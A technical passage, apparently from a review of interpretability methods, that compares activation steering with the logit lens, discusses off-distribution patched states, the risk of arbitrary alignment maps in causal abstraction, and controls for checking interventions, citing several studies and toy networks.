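Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared this kind of steering with the logit lens. The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's own final step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

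logits = LayerNorm(h) · W_U + b

LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, and the matrix W_U and the vector b convert it into a score for each token.

The study tested six language models on 12 tasks, making 72 cases. Steering counted as successful if average accuracy exceeded 10 per cent at the best layer and strength. For most tasks, the lens counted as successful if the correct token was among its top ten in more than 10 per cent of examples at the best layer.

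| | Lens succeeds | Lens fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeds | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens could read the answer but steering failed, but found only three, compared with ten where steering worked and the lens failed. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88.0 per cent accuracy, while the lens never found the answer in more than 5.6 per cent of examples. Nadaf also writes that steering was at least as accurate as the lens on every task in every model, but the three cases where only the lens worked contradict this.

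The ten cases do not show that steering used information that was present but unreadable. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering, in which the model may not have worked out the answer. The vector could have started the task and left later layers to find the capital. This would also explain why the vectors themselves gave incoherent lists of words when passed through the lens, since one vector that works for every country cannot contain each country's capital.

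The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the very next token. Even with steering, the lens detected the capital in at most 7.8 per cent of examples at any layer in base Llama. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual scores for the next token. If Nadaf included that layer, most of the correct answers must have come later in the text or begun with a different token from the one Nadaf checked for.

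### Why a fixed readout can miss information

The logit lens has no trained parts of its own, so it cannot succeed by memorising labels. But it also cannot adapt to each layer, which makes its failures less informative. It uses W_U, which is suited to the last layer, and earlier layers may hold the answer in another form. Suppose a middle layer has the state (s, 0, 0), a later layer copies s from the first coordinate to the second, and the output depends only on the second. At the middle layer, the lens gives the same scores for both values of s, although a linear probe could read s perfectly.

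Nadaf tested for this with a trained nonlinear probe and a control with shuffled labels. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, the lens's top ten predictions included the first letter of a word in 8.1 per cent of examples, compared with 91.2 per cent for the probe and 34.6 per cent for its control.

The other five cases are still weak evidence that the information is absent. Three involve the colours of objects, where there are so few possible answers that ten guesses usually include the right one. The control therefore scored at least as high as the real probe, so comparing them could detect little, even if the information was there. Another involves synonyms, where many of the test answers had probably never appeared as labels in training.

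### Activations outside their usual range

The misleading patch in the three-number network produced the state (0, 1, −1), which no input can produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that patching individual coordinates will produce such states for almost any shape of natural distribution. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Over enough pairs, patching avoids this problem only if the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

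The paper also measured the problem in three methods used on language models: steering with a difference of averages, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. All three produced altered states that differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

This does not invalidate every experiment of this kind. A change v to the state is harmless to the later computation ψ if

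ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

for all the states x under study. In the example, moving h1 from 1 to 0 is harmless in this sense, while moving h3 from 0 to −1 opens the idle pathway. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the claim. Two later layers might cancel a change between them, so that it leaves the output alone but gives a false picture of the first of those layers. An edit may also affect behaviour that the experiment does not measure.

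Distance from the natural states is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether an intervention misleads. The misleading state (0, 1, −1) is 1.41 from the nearest natural state. Patching h2 gives (1, −1, 0), which is farther away, at 2, yet it correctly identifies the number that drives the output. Unnatural states can also be useful. Editing a model's state to represent impossible Othello boards showed how later layers use individual tiles.

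As a partial remedy, the paper's search for a direction penalises edited states that are far from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought edited states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In small artificial tasks, penalising only the dimensions that affect the output made interventions work better on unfamiliar cases. The paper presents the method as a first step, and an edit that keeps states close to natural ones may still bypass the normal pathway.

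### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS belongs to an approach called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose an alignment map, which translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable by patching the corresponding part of the hidden state, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. The share of patches for which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

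The result depends on which alignment maps the researchers allow. Suppose a network has the hidden state (a, b), where each number is 0 or 1, and answers yes only if both are 1. A researcher proposes that the network first computes e, which is 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise, and then answers yes if e and a are both 1. The alignment map translates (a, b) into (e, a).

In a run with (1, 0), e is 0 and a is 1, so the answer is no. The researcher replaces e with the value 1 from a run with (0, 0). The alignment map translates e = 1 and a = 1 back into the hidden state (1, 1), and the network answers yes, as the algorithm predicts. This intervention works for every pair of runs, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. However, the alignment map, not the network, compares a with b.

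Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same answers, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that some hidden state can produce each possible output.

They also tested this on the task with two names, using Pythia language models. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

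One response is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the map in the example, because no linear function of a and b gives 1 exactly when they are equal. Most studies that use causal abstraction already make this restriction. Sutter and colleagues reply that it assumes networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Researchers who use only linear maps can therefore miss real structure, but if they allow any map, they can find structure anywhere.

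The same problem arises with complex probes, and a similar control can help. As Pythia trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A researcher could therefore compare the trained network with a random one, using equally complex maps, and count only the difference as evidence. Linear maps need this control too, since Makelov and colleagues used DAS, a linear method, to find their direction in an MLP with random weights.

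### Checking an intervention

The simplest check is whether the edited output still makes sense. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four language models towards topics such as coffee and chess on 210 open-ended prompts. They measured how often the topic appeared and had another language model rate each text for grammar, consistency and relevance. A text that only repeated "coffee" would succeed on the first measure but fail on the second. Steering often made the texts less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

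Coherent text after steering shows that the intervention did no gross damage, but the intervention may still have worked through a pathway that is normally idle. GPT-2's answer, for example, is equally fluent whether it ends in "Mary" or "John".

Random directions of equal size are a weak control for a fitted direction, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions usually has very little effect. In the three-number network, patching along random directions lowers the logit by 1.33 on average, compared with 3 for the misleading direction. A stricter control repeats the whole search on a component with random weights. It is also useful to compare against patching the whole component, which reveals the problem in the example.

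An experimenter should also check, for example with the selectivity score, that the edit leaves unrelated properties alone. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou et al., 2026) describes a method meant to change only one attribute, such as an object's colour, in models that answer questions about images. The experimenter asks the model a question about the attribute and calculates how small changes to the image's representation would alter the scores of the possible answers. This gives a direction based on the model's own computation instead of a separately trained probe.

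Such a direction shows what could affect the output, but not what varies in normal operation. The same calculation gives (0, 2, 3) for the three-number network, with the largest weight on h3, which never changes. A good direction must both affect the output and vary in normal operation. The choice of components also matters. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a small set of attention heads worked better when the heads were chosen by their causal effect than with probes.

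The most direct check compares the edited run with a run on an input that really has the new property. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define steerability in this way for π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Let ζ(x) be the value of a property for input x, and x′ an input with a different value. If w is the weight vector of a linear probe, the edit is

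z̃ = z(x) + [(ζ(x′) − ζ(x)) / ‖w‖²] · w

The edit changes the probe's reading by the right amount. The steerability score is the average distance between the actions the model produces from z̃ and those it produces from z(x′), so a low score means that the edit affects the model's actions much as the real change does.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used a linear probe to predict task progress, measured as the share of the task's time that remains, with an R² of 0.95. But the prediction hardly changed when they changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", so the probe seemed not to use the instruction. They call a property weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on ordinary inputs, and strongly decodable if the probe also responds correctly to changes like this one. A second probe, trained with swapped instructions, did respond to them, but its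 R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then steered along the first probe's direction to advance progress by a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers did not detect the advance, and the robot's actions stayed far from the demonstration's actions at that later point. They conclude that progress is not steerable.

This test is hard to pass even if the model uses the progress signal. By the later moment, the robot's arm has also moved, and the right action depends on where the arm is, so changing progress alone is unlikely to reproduce that action. A fairer test would compare two inputs that differ in progress and as little else as possible.

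Matching outputs don't rule out a misleading patch either. In the three-number network, the misleading patch gives a logit of −1 and a real run with s = −1 gives −2, so comparing outputs is enough to tell them apart. But if the weight on h3 were 4 instead of 3, both logits would be −2, and the experimenter would have to compare the hidden states, which are (0, 1, −1) after the patch and (−1, −1, 0) in the real run.
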